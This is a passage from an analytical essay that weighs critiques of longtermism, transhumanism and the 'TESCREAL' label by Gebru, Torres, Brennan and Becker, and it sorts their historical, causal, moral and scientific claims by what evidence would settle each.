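Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* connected the email with Bostrom's published work, where he had listed "dysgenic pressures" among the threats to humanity. The phrase, which appears in his 2002 paper on existential risks, refers to the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children and so lower the population's intelligence, an old worry of eugenicists. But he also wrote there that IQ scores had been rising, and that natural selection was too slow to have much effect before new technology made the matter irrelevant.

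The email is solid evidence of what Bostrom was willing to write at 23 and of what he thought that audience would tolerate. One message can't show what most Extropians believed, though Gebru and Torres quote others like it. The email has no bearing on whether a deceptive machine could pass a safety test, but it matters more to a reader deciding how far to trust his judgement about which human traits are worth improving.

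### Shared members and shared beliefs

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the acronym can help an outsider follow conversations in Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, who have different programmes but share assumptions about voting and free speech that a medieval peasant would find striking. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share premises as if they shared all their conclusions, although many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

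Overlapping membership is a poor guide to belief for another reason. If a movement of 10,000 people and one of 500 share 300 members, 60 per cent of the small movement belongs to the large one, but only 3 per cent of the large movement belongs to the small one. A critic who starts with the small movement will find many connections to the large one, but most of the large movement's members may never have met anyone in the small one.

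Torres has a stronger case against longtermist arithmetic. Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10^58 digital people. If each counts as much as a person alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^48 is worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Torres asks what such reasoning would forbid. Brennan replies that philosophers generally treat these results as paradoxes to solve, and that people work on AI risk because they think the danger is large and near. This reply describes fairly what people do, but it doesn't remove the problem from the theory, and Brennan admits that these communities have no principled way to decide when to stop following an argument.

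Brennan also thinks much of the quarrel is about facts. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at one in ten. Anyone who accepts both figures will give AI priority, even if they count only living people, but people who think the AI figure is absurd won't.

Brennan responds to the charge that these visions are a secular religion by pointing out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and he sees nothing sinister in that.

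The most general reply is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Galton developed regression and correlation while studying heredity, and scientists who find eugenics repellent use both every day. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that the complaint about secular millenarianism itself repeats religious and political arguments from the early and middle twentieth century, but that origin would not refute the complaint either.

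Critics can answer that origins still show whose interests the founders considered. Galton and his followers decided who was "unfit" without asking the people concerned, and a movement that inherits their measure of a good life may also leave those people's views out. This argument is less persuasive for claims about the price of computing, which is the same whoever plots it, than for claims such as "intelligence makes a life better" and "AGI will benefit all of humanity". Those depend on somebody's judgement of what is good for other people, so it makes sense to ask who was consulted.

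Gebru and Torres give present-day examples. An OpenAI contractor paid some Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. An executive at Lesan AI, which translates Ethiopian languages, said that investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made Lesan obsolete, although the large models did badly in those languages. These complaints do not depend on what Huxley believed. The history is a reason to look for such cases, but they have to be judged on their own evidence.

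### Becker and technological salvation

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, combined several of these criticisms in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that treats every problem as technical, suits the business interests of technology companies and promises escape from ordinary limits, including death. The book covers Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the longtermists, as well as Musk's plans for Mars and Jeff Bezos's plans for space colonies.

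Becker makes a good case that growth has physical limits. Moving into space, which Bezos has argued people must do so that growth can continue, would only postpone reaching them. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, people would need the sun's entire output in a little over a thousand years, and twice that output 23 years later.

Becker is less convincing when he moves from one vision to another. Poisonous soil and radiation are excellent reasons not to expect a city on Mars soon, but they have no bearing on whether software will learn to do research. A reader could think Becker had refuted forecasts of powerful AI when he had mainly refuted other things that the same people believe. Kurzweil's motives are likewise not evidence about the date he forecasts for the singularity. He has kept his late father's papers in the hope that an AI could one day use them to recreate him. This helps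 explain why he wants the singularity to come, and it should make readers check his evidence carefully.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, explains bold predictions about AI in less theological terms. He attributes them partly to vague basic concepts and the worldviews of the people involved, and partly to the temptation to exploit the upheaval around AI. People who sell AI have a reason to call it world-changing even if they don't hope to live forever.

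These critics make several kinds of claim, and different evidence would settle each.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Huxley promoted both eugenics and transhumanism | historical | his writings and offices, which confirm it |
| transhumanist circles helped to start AGI laboratories | historical | letters, theses and funding records, which confirm it for DeepMind and partly for OpenAI |
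| these beliefs drive the whole AGI race | causal | comparison with companies whose leaders don't hold them |
| choosing embryos for predicted IQ repeats the wrong of eugenics | moral | whether the wrong lay in coercion, in ranking people, or in both |
| talk of extinction distracts from present harms | partly factual, partly moral | where money and attention go, and how much each harm matters |
| superintelligence is impossible or far off | scientific | research on AI, whatever anyone's motives |

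The critics most often go beyond their evidence when they make claims about what these beliefs caused. The beliefs help explain why DeepMind and OpenAI started when they did, but after ChatGPT's release any large software company had a commercial reason to compete.

Becker's political argument depends least on whether the visions are realistic. He objects to a few very rich men choosing a future for everyone else, and wants governments to tax away the largest fortunes. If the singularity is a fantasy, those men are wasting money that could have done some good. If Kurzweil is right, the objection is stronger, because the owners of the first superintelligence would have more power than any billionaire has now. Musk, Altman and Sutskever all worried about somebody else having that power.
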